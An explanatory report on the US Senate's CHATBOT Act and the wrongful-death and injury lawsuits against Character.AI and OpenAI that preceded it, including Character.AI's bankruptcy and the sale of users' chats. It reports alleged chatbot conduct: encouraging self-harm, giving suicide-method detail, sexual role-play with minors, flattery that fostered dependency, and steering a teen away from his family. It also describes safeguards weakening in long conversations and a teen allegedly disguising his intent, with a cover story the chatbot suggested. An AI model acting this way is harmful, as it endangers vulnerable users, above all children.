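# The chatbot harm lawsuits and child mental-health concerns behind the CHATBOT Act

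## What is the CHATBOT Act, and what reasons were given for it?

The CHATBOT Act is a bill before the US Senate that would give parents control over how their children use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots. Senators Ted Cruz (Republican, Texas), Brian Schatz (Democrat, Hawaii), John Curtis (Republican, Utah), and Adam Schiff (Democrat, California) introduced it as S. 4407 on 28 April 2026. The name stands for Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which Cruz chairs, has since approved the bill unanimously.

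The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), as introduced, centres on the family account, which would let a parent set limits on a minor's chatbot use and read the conversations. A child under 13 could use a chatbot only through such an account. A teen, meaning anyone from 13 to 17, would need verifiable parental consent to open any account, and the company would have to make reasonable efforts to establish that the person consenting is the parent. Family accounts would be optional for teens. If the parent declined one, the teen's safety settings would stay fixed at their most protective level, according to the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Schatz, Cruz Introduce New Bill To Protect Kids On AI Chatbot Platforms*. These requirements would apply only where the company knows, or the circumstances fairly imply that it knows, that the user is a minor.

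### Which chatbots, and what kind of lawsuits

The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) defines a chatbot as a program that simulates human conversation by generating responses to a user's prompts. The early chatbot ELIZA, from 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and returning scripted lines. Current chatbots run on large language models, which developers train on huge quantities of text, and can respond in context to almost anything a user brings up.

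A general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, converses on any subject. A companion chatbot takes the role of a friend, a partner or a fictional character, and the Congressional Research Service gives Character.AI and Replika as examples. The two overlap in use because people also turn to general-purpose chatbots when they are lonely or distressed, though the makers neither designed nor marketed them for that.

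The CHATBOT Act's definition covers any AI that holds open-ended conversations, regardless of this distinction, with exceptions for scripted systems, narrow tools such as customer service, and educational products. A House bill, the CHAT Act (H.R. 7218), would define a companion chatbot by its primary purpose of simulating friendship, emotional interaction or therapy, which would probably exclude ChatGPT. The choice of definition matters because the two deaths that have drawn the most attention in Congress involved different kinds of chatbot. One boy used Character.AI, and the other used ChatGPT, at first for homework.

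Both families sued. A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Glossary of Terms* defines as the document in which the plaintiff tells the court how and why the defendant broke the law. Nothing in the complaint has been proven at that stage. In a wrongful-death suit, surviving relatives argue that the defendant was at fault for a death and seek damages for it. Several of the chatbot suits also rest on product liability, the law that holds sellers responsible for harm from defective products.

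Many civil cases never reach a verdict because the two sides settle, meaning they resolve the dispute without a trial. Often one side pays the other. According to the US federal courts' definition, which appears in Public.Law's *Settlement*, settlements usually include no admission of fault. A settlement therefore neither proves nor disproves the complaint's allegations, and the parties commonly agree to keep its terms confidential.

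### How the lawsuits entered the story

*U.S. lawmakers take on AI chatbots, fraud in new bills* (Godoy, 2026), a Reuters report published the day the bill was introduced, linked it to several product-liability suits against OpenAI. One was brought by the parents of a teenager who died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT had coached the teenager in self-harm.

The sponsors described the bill in two Senate Commerce Committee documents, the press release *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control* and the one-page summary *CHATBOT Act*. Both refer to "reports" of chatbots encouraging self-harm, but neither names a lawsuit, a family or a chatbot company.

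Committee staff told reporters that the bill drew on recent hearings and on input from parents' advocates, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*. AI companies had also seen the text, and staff expected to make changes. They said they wanted a law that courts would not strike down under the First Amendment's protection of free speech, as courts have done with many state laws on children's online safety.

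Axios does not identify the hearings. In November 2025, a House subcommittee held one on the risks and benefits of chatbots. A Senate hearing two months earlier is more likely to be connected to the lawsuits, because the plaintiffs testified there.

### The hearing of 16 September 2025

Lima-Strong (2025), in *US Senate Hearing On 'Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots'*, called the hearing the first major one US lawmakers had held on chatbot safety. The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, led by Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, held the hearing. Cruz belongs to that subcommittee, but the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), does not list him as present.

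Three of the five witnesses were parents with lawsuits under way. Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Orlando, Florida, had filed a wrongful-death suit against Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its two founders and Google after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14. Matthew Raine, from Orange County, California, lost his son Adam to suicide at 16 in April 2025, after Adam had spent months talking with ChatGPT. Raine told the senators that the family had thought ChatGPT was a study tool and had not known that Adam was suicidal. The third parent, a mother from East Texas, testified as Jane Doe and was speaking publicly for the first time. She blames Character.AI for her son's self-harm and his break with the family, and she said that he was living in a residential treatment centre.

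No one answered the parents on the companies' behalf. Hawley said he had invited Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and representatives of other companies, but that none had come. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a post the same day promising to put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenage users. In *Age, content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots*, Andrews reported that post and a lawsuit filed that day against Character.AI by the parents of a 13-year-old who had died by suicide.

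The parents wanted different things from Congress, and most of them went beyond parental controls:

- Doe asked for safety testing and outside certification before companies release AI products to children. She also wanted families to keep the right to go to court. By her account, Character.AI had pushed her claim into arbitration, a private procedure outside the courts, by relying on terms her son supposedly accepted at 15 that cap the company's liability at $100.
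- Garcia asked for age verification strict enough to keep everyone under 18 off chatbots altogether. She also wanted Congress to make the companies release their internal research.
- Raine asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or else withdraw GPT-4o, the model his son had used. He wanted chatbots to refuse all discussion of suicide and self-harm with minors.

Raine called parental controls "the very, very minimum". He objected that they do nothing about how the chatbot behaves, and he did not want a 20-year-old to have the conversations his son had had either. Doe said that her family had set screen-time limits and parental controls, and that her son had got past them. Those were general controls on his phone use, whereas the ones in the CHATBOT Act are specific to chatbots and would show a parent the conversations themselves. Still, the sponsors chose to build on parental controls,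 a kind of tool that two of the three parents had described as insufficient.

Within days of the CHATBOT Act's introduction, Garcia, Adam Raine's parents and another mother wrote to the leaders of the Judiciary and Commerce committees in support of Hawley's rival GUARD Act, which would bar chatbots from interacting with anyone under 18. Hundreds of others signed the letter. According to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots*, the letter did not name the CHATBOT Act, but it criticised proposals that place most of the burden on children and parents, and safeguards weak enough for technology companies to accept. OpenAI had by then signalled its approval of the Cruz and Schatz approach.

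The other two witnesses spoke about children in general, and their arguments were closer to those the sponsors later used. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, cited the group's polling, which found that three in four teens had used AI companions, while only 37 per cent of parents knew that their children were using AI. He asked for a ban on companion chatbots for minors and for reliable age checks.

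Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association based his argument on how teenagers develop socially. He said they are unusually sensitive to social feedback and slower than adults to stop doing something rewarding. He argued that a chatbot that agrees with nearly everything deprives them of practice in disagreement and compromise, and takes up time they could spend with other people. Prinstein also said that the quality of adolescent friendships predicts health and even mortality decades later. When pressed on the long-term effects of chatbots, he said much more research was needed because the technology was so new. His evidence was about the value of human relationships, and he inferred from it that chatbots damage them.

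### What each senator said

The four sponsors issued a joint press release, but each gave his own reason for the bill. Cruz said chatbots had developed so fast that many parents were "in the dark", and that Congress could put them back in control. He mentioned no particular injury, and he spoke about AI's potential for children's education and about American leadership in AI as much as about danger.

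Schatz was more specific, citing reports of chatbots encouraging children to hurt themselves. He said chatbots were replacing real relationships for some children and cutting them off from family and friends. Unlike Cruz and Curtis, he also presented the bill as a way to hold AI companies accountable.

Curtis objected to manipulative design in products that were becoming part of children's schooling and daily life. He wanted parents, not algorithms, to "hold the reins". Schiff gave the longest list of harms: self-harm, emotional dependency, violence and exploitation. He also spoke of tragic consequences in California and across the country, which was the closest any of the four came to mentioning the lawsuits, and called the bill a first step. In June 2026 he and Curtis followed it with a broader bill, the SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855), citing children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support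 and companionship, as Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) reported.

When the Senate Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act, Cruz said it would help parents protect children from content that is obscene or that glorifies suicide, according to the committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. He had mentioned neither subject in his April statement.

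### The claims in the one-page summary

The fullest factual case for the bill is in the one-page summary that the Senate Commerce Committee issued with it. The summary contains five sets of claims that can be checked against evidence.

1. Most American teenagers, and a large percentage of younger children, report using AI chatbots.
2. Some chatbots have encouraged self-harm, fostered emotional dependency and exposed minors to sexually explicit content. The committee attributes this to reports that "have alleged" it.
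3. Chatbots may weaken children's memory recall and their ability to tell human relationships from non-human ones. For this the committee appeals to research, but cites no study.
4. These dangers can grow in prolonged conversations. Part of the committee's explanation is "drift", the weakening of a chatbot's intended behaviour, safeguards included, as a conversation goes on.
5. Some companies use rewards, nudges and notifications that can keep children hooked. They may also exploit minors' data for targeted advertising and encourage them to spend money inside the product.

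These claims need different kinds of proof. A good survey can settle the first. The second is only about "some" chatbots, so a few well-documented cases would establish it, though they would not show how often such things happen or whether a chatbot caused any particular death. The third is about cause and effect in a child's development, so testing it would require comparing children who use chatbots with similar children who do not, preferably over years. The claim about long conversations is easier to test, at least for drift, because anyone with access to a chatbot can run long conversations and record when its safeguards fail. For the last claim, it is easy to check whether a chatbot uses rewards or notifications, but finding out whether they keep a child hooked again requires evidence of cause and effect.

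The sponsors treated part of this as unsettled. Their bill would direct the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research, to study how companionship with chatbots affects minors' mental health and their social lives offline. The study would also cover sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user when it should not. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would have to analyse how many messages, or how much time, pass before a chatbot drifts. Neither assignment mentions children's memory recall.

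## What do the lawsuits against Character.AI allege, and how have they ended?

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, in what she describes as the first wrongful-death case in the United States against an AI company over a suicide. Other families also sued the company. In 2026 it settled with Garcia and several of those families, filed for bankruptcy and auctioned its chatbot platform. None of the settled cases reached a jury, so no court has found that the chatbots caused the injuries the families describe.

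### How Character.AI works

Character Technologies launched Character.AI in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. Users can invent characters, give them personalities and publish them for other people to talk to, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The site also has premade characters, and many of both kinds imitate famous people or fictional characters, according to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. A language model writes every character's replies.

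Open-ended chat easily turns into role-play, in which the user and the character act out a story together. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that characters have served young users as friends, therapists and romantic partners. The characters can also remember what a user told them earlier. In her written statement to the Senate, *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia argued that the company had designed this memory, together with flattery and constant availability, to make children emotionally dependent. She cited press reports that the average user spent more than two hours a day with the characters.

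The company had described a "closed-loop strategy" in which it trained its own language model, ran the characters on it and used the resulting chats for further training. Children's messages therefore helped to build the product. This issue came up again when the company tried to sell its assets.

### Why Google is a defendant

Garcia sued Google, which neither owned nor ran Character.AI, on the theory that it had helped create the product. Garcia's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) cites the history between the two companies as support. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on conversational AI at Google. They wanted Google to release a chatbot to the public, but it declined, reportedly because the system did not meet its safety and fairness standards. They left in November 2021 and founded Character Technologies. In May 2023 the startup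 entered a partnership to use Google's cloud computing. In August 2024 the founders announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google hired them back, along with several colleagues, and licensed the startup's language model.

Garcia also alleges that Google contributed money, staff, intellectual property and technology to Character.AI, and that everyone involved understood the founders' departure as a way around Google's own safety rules. She alleges this "upon information and belief", the phrase lawyers use when a plaintiff believes something but doesn't yet have direct knowledge of it. The $2.7 billion deal is well documented, but it came five months after her son's death, so it is better evidence of who profited from the technology than of who designed the chatbot he used.

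Google has maintained that it is separate from Character.AI and had no part in designing or managing Character.AI's models. Google, Character Technologies and the founders all asked the court to dismiss the claims against them, according to the *Order* on those requests from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide on 28 February 2024, aged 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, told the Senate that he had spent his last months talking with a chatbot that acted as his romantic partner, engaged in sexual role-play with him and posed as a licensed psychotherapist. *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) reports that she had thought he was using "something like a video game".

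She alleges that the chatbot sent Sewell, a child, sexually explicit messages and encouraged his suicide. She also says that when he confided suicidal thoughts, it never told him that it was not human or that he should talk to a person who could help. The platform had no means of alerting an adult.

Garcia filed the suit on 22 October 2024 in the federal court in Orlando, naming Google's parent company, Alphabet, as a further defendant. Two of her claims come from product liability:

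- **Design defect.** She argues that Character.AI was not reasonably safe for ordinary customers or for minors, and that a safer design was feasible at little or no extra cost.
- **Failure to warn.** She argues that the defendants alone knew of the product's dangers and did not adequately warn children or parents about them.

She added claims for negligence, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress, among others. She also wanted the company to stop using Sewell's data to train its product.

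In her complaint, Garcia anticipates two defences. The first is Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. Garcia argues that Character.AI produces its own content, so the harm did not come from third parties. The second is the user agreement. Garcia states that she never accepted one, and she rejects any that Sewell accepted as a minor. Companies can use such agreements to push plaintiffs into arbitration, as Jane Doe says happened to her.

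Her allegations about what the chatbot wrote are the easiest to check, because records of the conversations exist and she attached examples to her Senate statement. It is much harder to establish whether those messages caused Sewell's death. It is also hard to establish whether the company knew how dangerous its product was, because the complaint relies heavily on press reports and interviews with the founders for that claim. A trial would have let both sides question witnesses and experts on these points.

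Character Technologies asked the court in January 2025 to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write. The judge allowed part of the suit to proceed in May 2025. According to Garcia, by September 2025 the company was also claiming Sewell's final messages as trade secrets, and she had not been allowed to read them, although her lawyers had.

In January 2026 Garcia agreed to settle with both Character Technologies and Google. The amount is undisclosed, according to Harrison Dupré's report of 2 December 2026 in Futurism, so it cannot be used to judge how strong the parties thought the case was. Google's agreement to settle does not establish that it helped build the product.

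### Montoya and the Texas families

Juliana Peralta, the daughter of Cynthia Montoya of Thornton, Colorado, was 13 when she died by suicide in November 2023. Her parents sued on the day of the September 2025 Senate hearing, almost a year after Garcia. According to Nhando's summary, their complaint alleges that Juliana opened her account less than three months before her death and became intensely dependent on a chatbot called "Hero". The chatbot allegedly used role-play and affirmation to draw her away from her family. Her parents say the platform gave them no way to oversee her activity.

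Such a short period could support either side. The family could have pointed to how quickly the dependence formed. The company could have asked what else was happening in Juliana's life, and whether she turned to the chatbot because she was already in distress. She died about three months before Sewell and long before Garcia sued, so the family could not have argued that his case had warned the company. They would have needed other evidence that the company knew of the danger in 2023.

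Garcia alleges that the company marketed the app as appropriate for children under 13 until about August 2024. If so, both children used Character.AI while the company was marketing it as suitable for children younger than they were. In her later Senate statement, Garcia said the advertised minimum age was 12.

The Texas cases concern children who survived. Two families sued together in December 2024, one over a 17-year-old boy and the other over an 11-year-old girl. The boy's family alleges that chatbots encouraged him to harm himself and turned him against his parents. They say that after he complained about limits on his screen time, a chatbot expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. The girl's family alleges that she began using the app at nine and that it exposed her to sexual content.

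The Texas suits broaden the case against the company by alleging injuries that built up while the child was still living at home. In Garcia and Montoya, the families attribute a child's death to the child's attachment to a character. The Texas suits also complicate any remedy that relies on parents, because the boy's family allege that the chatbot attacked his parents' authority just as they tried to use it.

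### What the complaints share, and the company's reply

The families say their children became dependent on a character and withdrew from the people around them, and that the platform did not alert parents. Sexual role-play is central to Garcia's account, and sexual content is also at issue in Texas. According to Nhando's summary, the Montoya complaint alleges that the chatbot isolated Juliana from her family through role-play and affirmation.

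According to Nhando, a central allegation in these cases and those against OpenAI is that the platforms recognised signs of a crisis and failed to act, whether by design or omission. Character.AI's failure to act is better documented than its recognition of a crisis. Garcia says the platform had no mechanism to protect her son, which suggests that nobody at the company may have known he was in danger. Ignoring a crisis after detecting it is different from never looking for one, although a jury could find a company at fault for either.

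In November 2025, after these suits, the company stopped offering open-ended chat to users under 18. In a statement that Giella quotes, it called these "extraordinary steps for our company" and said they were more conservative than its competitors' in many respects. In 2026 it announced further measures, including helping users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm find mental health resources. Character Technologies has made these changes without accepting that its earlier design was defective. But they bear on Garcia's claim that a safer design was feasible, because they show that the company could withdraw open-ended chat from minors and keep the rest of the platform running.

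State officials have since made some of the same allegations. The Kentucky Attorney General's Office alleges in its suit that Character.AI lacks parental controls and adequate content filtering.

### What the bankruptcy means for claimants

The January settlements covered the Colorado and Texas families as well as Garcia, but they did not end the litigation. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that the company still faced private lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had pushed children to suicide and self-harm, along with investigations by US states and international regulators.

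By then Character Technologies had filed for bankruptcy in Delaware, on 12 October 2026, under Chapter 11, which lets a company deal with its debts and sell its assets under a court's supervision. In the Character.AI Team's *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) mainly cites high costs, but also lists "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The lawsuits therefore contributed, but the company had also never earned enough to cover the platform's running costs, so its collapse is weak evidence about the merits of the families' claims.

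A bankruptcy filing normally freezes lawsuits against the bankrupt company. Families who had already received their settlement money face little risk from that. Anyone still owed money, or still suing, generally has to claim a share of what the company has left after paying the costs of the bankruptcy and the lenders whose loans are secured by its assets.

Character.AI's bankruptcy may leave little for its creditors to share. The company filed with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The auction on 1 December produced two winning bids, according to the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition would take over the platform, including the brand, apps and AI models, for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, of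 which only $24.7 million is cash, The News International reported. Disney would pay $20 million, mainly for a permanent but non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Disney's payment and the cash from the larger bid total about $45 million, which is less than the debt even before lawyers' and bankers' fees.

Claimants probably cannot recover the difference from the new owner. The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to the court notice reproduced in the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer on those terms is ordinarily liable only for what it does with the platform after the sale, so claims about earlier injuries remain against the bankrupt company.

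This makes Google more important to any family still suing, because the freeze does not ordinarily protect other defendants and Google can afford to pay damages. But to collect from Google, a family would have to prove the allegations Garcia made largely on information and belief.

### What happens to minors' chats

The assets for sale also included children's conversations. Character.AI held the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The records include location-related data and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged, as Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Those scores could interest claimants because they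 show that the company sorted users by risk at some point. They would help the families of Sewell or Juliana only if the company was already doing this in 2023 or early 2024.

In October a coalition of 40 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to protect children and consumers in any sale, according to *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, wanted an independent privacy ombudsman to advise which data Character.AI could sell. The company replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

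The first bid for the platform intensified the dispute. Character Technologies chose Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder on 14 November, the day after the bidder was formed. Its initial offer was $10 million in cash, and the proposed agreement neither required it to keep the existing privacy protections nor restricted what it could do with the data, according to Hong. Character Technologies also tried to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, but the judge insisted on disclosure. Harrison Dupré reported that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

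By late November, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia had opposed the sale on those terms. They argued that state law barred the company from selling users' personal information, especially chats users had written as minors. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, added that Character.AI had promised users it would not sell their data. The coalition wanted the court to at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information from the sale.

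They appear to have won part of that. On 2 December the Character.AI Team announced that under-18 users' accounts, and the data associated with them, would not go to Smirks and Pangs. Adults' chat histories would move with the platform so that they could keep using their accounts. The company denied that the deal was a sale of data to a data buyer.

The exclusion of minors' accounts from the sale has limits. A child who gave a false age when signing up has an account that looks like an adult's. Accounts of users who have since turned 18 may also contain years of chats from when they were minors, which the attorneys general had specifically wanted to protect. The sale also includes the AI models. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, argued that the company may have built its assets from data it had no right to collect, and urged the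 court to pause the sale until it knew how the company had made the models. Excluding minors' accounts does not remove whatever a model has already learned from their chats. Garcia wanted to stop a similar harm when she asked for an end to training on Sewell's data.

In the announcement, the company also doesn't say whether it will delete the minors' records it keeps. Deleting them would protect most of these children's privacy, but the same records may be the main evidence for a family with a pending claim. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December 2026. If the judge approves them, the company expects to complete both sales by about the end of that month.

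## What do families and users suing OpenAI allege, and how does it answer?

Character Technologies settled with the first families to sue it and then went bankrupt. OpenAI has contested its cases, and can afford to because it is far richer: it was worth $500 billion when it answered the suit over Adam Raine's death in November 2025, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. At least 20 private suits have now been brought against it. They involve suicides, delusions, killings and medical advice, and most of the people allegedly harmed are adults.

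### Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT

Adam Raine, whose father testified at the September 2025 Senate hearing, was the third of four siblings. He played basketball and was considering a medical career, according to Tech Justice Law (2025), an advocacy group that helped bring the case. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025.

Matthew and Maria Raine later expanded their allegations in *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* (2025). They are suing OpenAI for wrongful death, design defect, failure to warn, negligence and unfair business practices. They want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

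By the Raines' account, Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and history homework. That autumn he began to confide in it. He asked why he felt lonely and without happiness, and told it that his dog and his grandmother had recently died. In December he first told it about suicidal thoughts. They allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, and that in late March and early April he told it about four suicide attempts within two weeks. He died on 11 April.

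The Raines say ChatGPT often responded to what Adam told it by gently suggesting that he seek help, and then carried on with the conversation. They also allege that it discouraged him from confiding in his mother and presented itself as the one who understood him. No conversation ended because of what he wrote, and nobody contacted his parents.

His use grew from less than an hour a day in December to nearly four hours a day by March, according to the complaint. The Raines blame features of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They say it stored personal details from one conversation to the next, used the language of human empathy, flattered him, and kept inviting him to continue. The stored details included his age, they allege. If so, OpenAI had a record that he was a minor, the kind of knowledge that would trigger the CHATBOT Act's requirements.

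### The alleged weakening of safeguards

OpenAI has written instructions for how ChatGPT should behave, which it has called the Model Spec since May 2024. The Raines allege that OpenAI twice weakened the instructions on self-harm before Adam died.

In July 2022, OpenAI introduced rules requiring ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". It replaced them on 8 May 2024, five days before it released GPT-4o. OpenAI now instructed ChatGPT to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources where applicable, and not to "change or quit the conversation".

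OpenAI made the second change on 12 February 2025, nine months after the release and two months before Adam's death. It moved suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section that called for extra care. The revised document still said that ChatGPT must not encourage or enable self-harm.

Anyone can compare these documents, so the changes should be easy to prove, but their meaning is more open to argument. The Raines read the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide. The passage they quote is narrower, and a person describing their own despair is not obviously asking for content that promotes self-harm. A flat refusal also gives someone in crisis no help. The Raines themselves cite an open letter in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT instead immediately state that it is not human and direct the user to a trusted person or a crisis line.

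It is also hard to show how the changes affected Adam. He started using ChatGPT regularly four months after the first change, so his chats can't show how he would have fared under the old rule. The Raines say that after the second change his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, with a tenfold increase in messages containing self-harm language. But they also say that ChatGPT was already discussing suicide methods with him in January. A worsening crisis could have produced much of the later increase even if the instructions had not changed.

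The family's other main allegation is that OpenAI rushed the release of GPT-4o. They say Altman moved the launch up to 13 May 2024, the day before a Google event, and personally overruled staff who wanted more time. They also say OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. They rely on press reports and public remarks by current and former employees for these claims.

Several of those remarks concern OpenAI's preparedness team, which looks for catastrophic risks. They are good evidence of haste, but they don't show that a longer review would have found the self-harm problem. The Raines also cite a more relevant test result, in which GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on self-harm instructions when testers sent single prompts, but 73.5 per cent in conversations of several turns. OpenAI published the lower score in August 2025, after Adam's death, and the Raines infer that it had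 originally relied on single prompts.

They also argue that OpenAI could have intervened. ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books, and it once refused Adam's request for a picture of a public figure. These refusals support their claim that a safer design was feasible, although recognising a request for a book is easier than judging whether a teenager is in danger.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said a full reading of his chats showed that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). On the same day, OpenAI published *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), where it promised to start from the facts and make its case respectfully.

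The company's factual defence has four parts.

**Earlier risk factors.** OpenAI says Adam told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. The Raines' complaint quotes him as saying they began when he was about 11. That makes it implausible that ChatGPT was the sole cause of his distress, but ChatGPT may still have made a vulnerable boy's situation worse, as his family allege.

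ChatGPT directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times", according to the filing quoted in Claims Journal (2025).

OpenAI says that in his last weeks, Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people around him and been ignored. The Raines draw on the same conversations to argue that ChatGPT was steering him away from his family. Both could be true. Adam's messages are evidence of how isolated he felt, but weaker evidence of what the people around him noticed or did.

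**Misuse.** OpenAI argues that the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Under its terms, users may not seek advice about self-harm, and they agree not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of truth. The company's lawyers also say Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

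The misuse argument is the weakest of the four on the facts. OpenAI could almost certainly foresee such conversations, since it had written instructions for them. The clause about relying on ChatGPT for the truth also fits the case poorly, because the family complains mostly about encouragement and dangerous detail, not false information. The Raines say ChatGPT itself first suggested the innocent explanation that Adam later used as a disguise. They also say he had told it openly about his suicidal thoughts many times, which was reason to doubt that explanation.

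### 377 flagged messages and 100 referrals

Each side uses a number to sum up the case. OpenAI cites its 100 referrals. The Raines say that OpenAI's moderation system, which automatically scores messages for dangerous content, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April.

The 377 flags, if the family can prove them, show that OpenAI's software could pick out many of Adam's messages and that the warning signs were increasing. But only 181 of the flags had a confidence score above 50 per cent, and only 23 had a score above 90 per cent. Even so, 23 such flags on a 16-year-old's account might seem enough to justify some response.

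The flags do not show that anyone at OpenAI saw them or that ChatGPT took the scores into account when it wrote its replies. The Raines say that OpenAI could also have analysed whole conversations and that doing so "would have revealed" the danger, which suggests that OpenAI did not do this. The moderation system also failed on the day Adam died, when it rated an image he uploaded as zero risk. That failure supports the claim that the product was defective, but it weakens the claim that OpenAI's systems recognised the crisis and let it continue.

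OpenAI's figure shows that ChatGPT did not simply encourage Adam, and that he saw many suggestions to seek help. But it leaves out what followed in each conversation, including any harmful replies. A referral followed by the information Adam had asked for would still count towards the 100, and the Raines describe exchanges of that kind. For one of them, their complaint quotes the harmful reply but only briefly summarizes, in brackets, ChatGPT's initial resistance and the crisis resources it offered, so readers see less of the help than of the harm.

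The two numbers are compatible. If every referral had followed a flagged message, more than a quarter of the flagged messages would have led to one, though neither side has said how many did. The referrals also support part of the family's case, because ChatGPT probably would not have pointed Adam to crisis resources so often unless it was detecting signs of distress. OpenAI's May 2024 instructions called for ChatGPT to do this, offering resources while staying in the conversation. To judge between the two accounts, a court would need the whole chat history, with the referrals and the harmful replies in order.

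The Raines also say ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because it would include any crisis message in which ChatGPT used the word.

### The seven suits of November 2025

On 6 November 2025, ten weeks after the Raines sued, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits in California. Both organisations had worked on Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI. The suits claim that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and harmful delusions even where they had no earlier mental health problems, according to Fortune (2025). If the plaintiffs can prove there were no earlier problems, OpenAI will not be able to rely on earlier risk factors as it does against the Raines.

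The lawyers summarised the seven suits in a petition to have one judge handle them together with Raine. The petition accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026).

| ChatGPT user | Age | Alleged harm |
|---|---|---|
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Death by suicide |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Death by suicide |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 or 32 (the petition gives both) | Death by suicide |
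| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Delusions and death by suicide |
| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts; survived |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts; survived |
| Allan Brooks | 48 | Delusions; survived |

Amaurie Lacey is the only minor among them. His father, Cedric Lacey, alleges that ChatGPT held long conversations with Amaurie about suicide, reinforced his suicidal thoughts, and did not end the conversations or bring in a human, according to Nhando. The allegation closely resembles the Raines'.

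The three survivors describe a different kind of injury. Allan Brooks, a businessman in Ontario, Canada, had used ChatGPT since 2023 to draft emails and help with work. He says in the *Brooks v. OpenAI Amended Complaint* (2025) that it was a useful tool for nearly two years before the trouble began without warning. A plaintiff in his position does not need to prove what caused a death, but he does need to show that ChatGPT created or reinforced his false beliefs and that he would not have developed them anyway.

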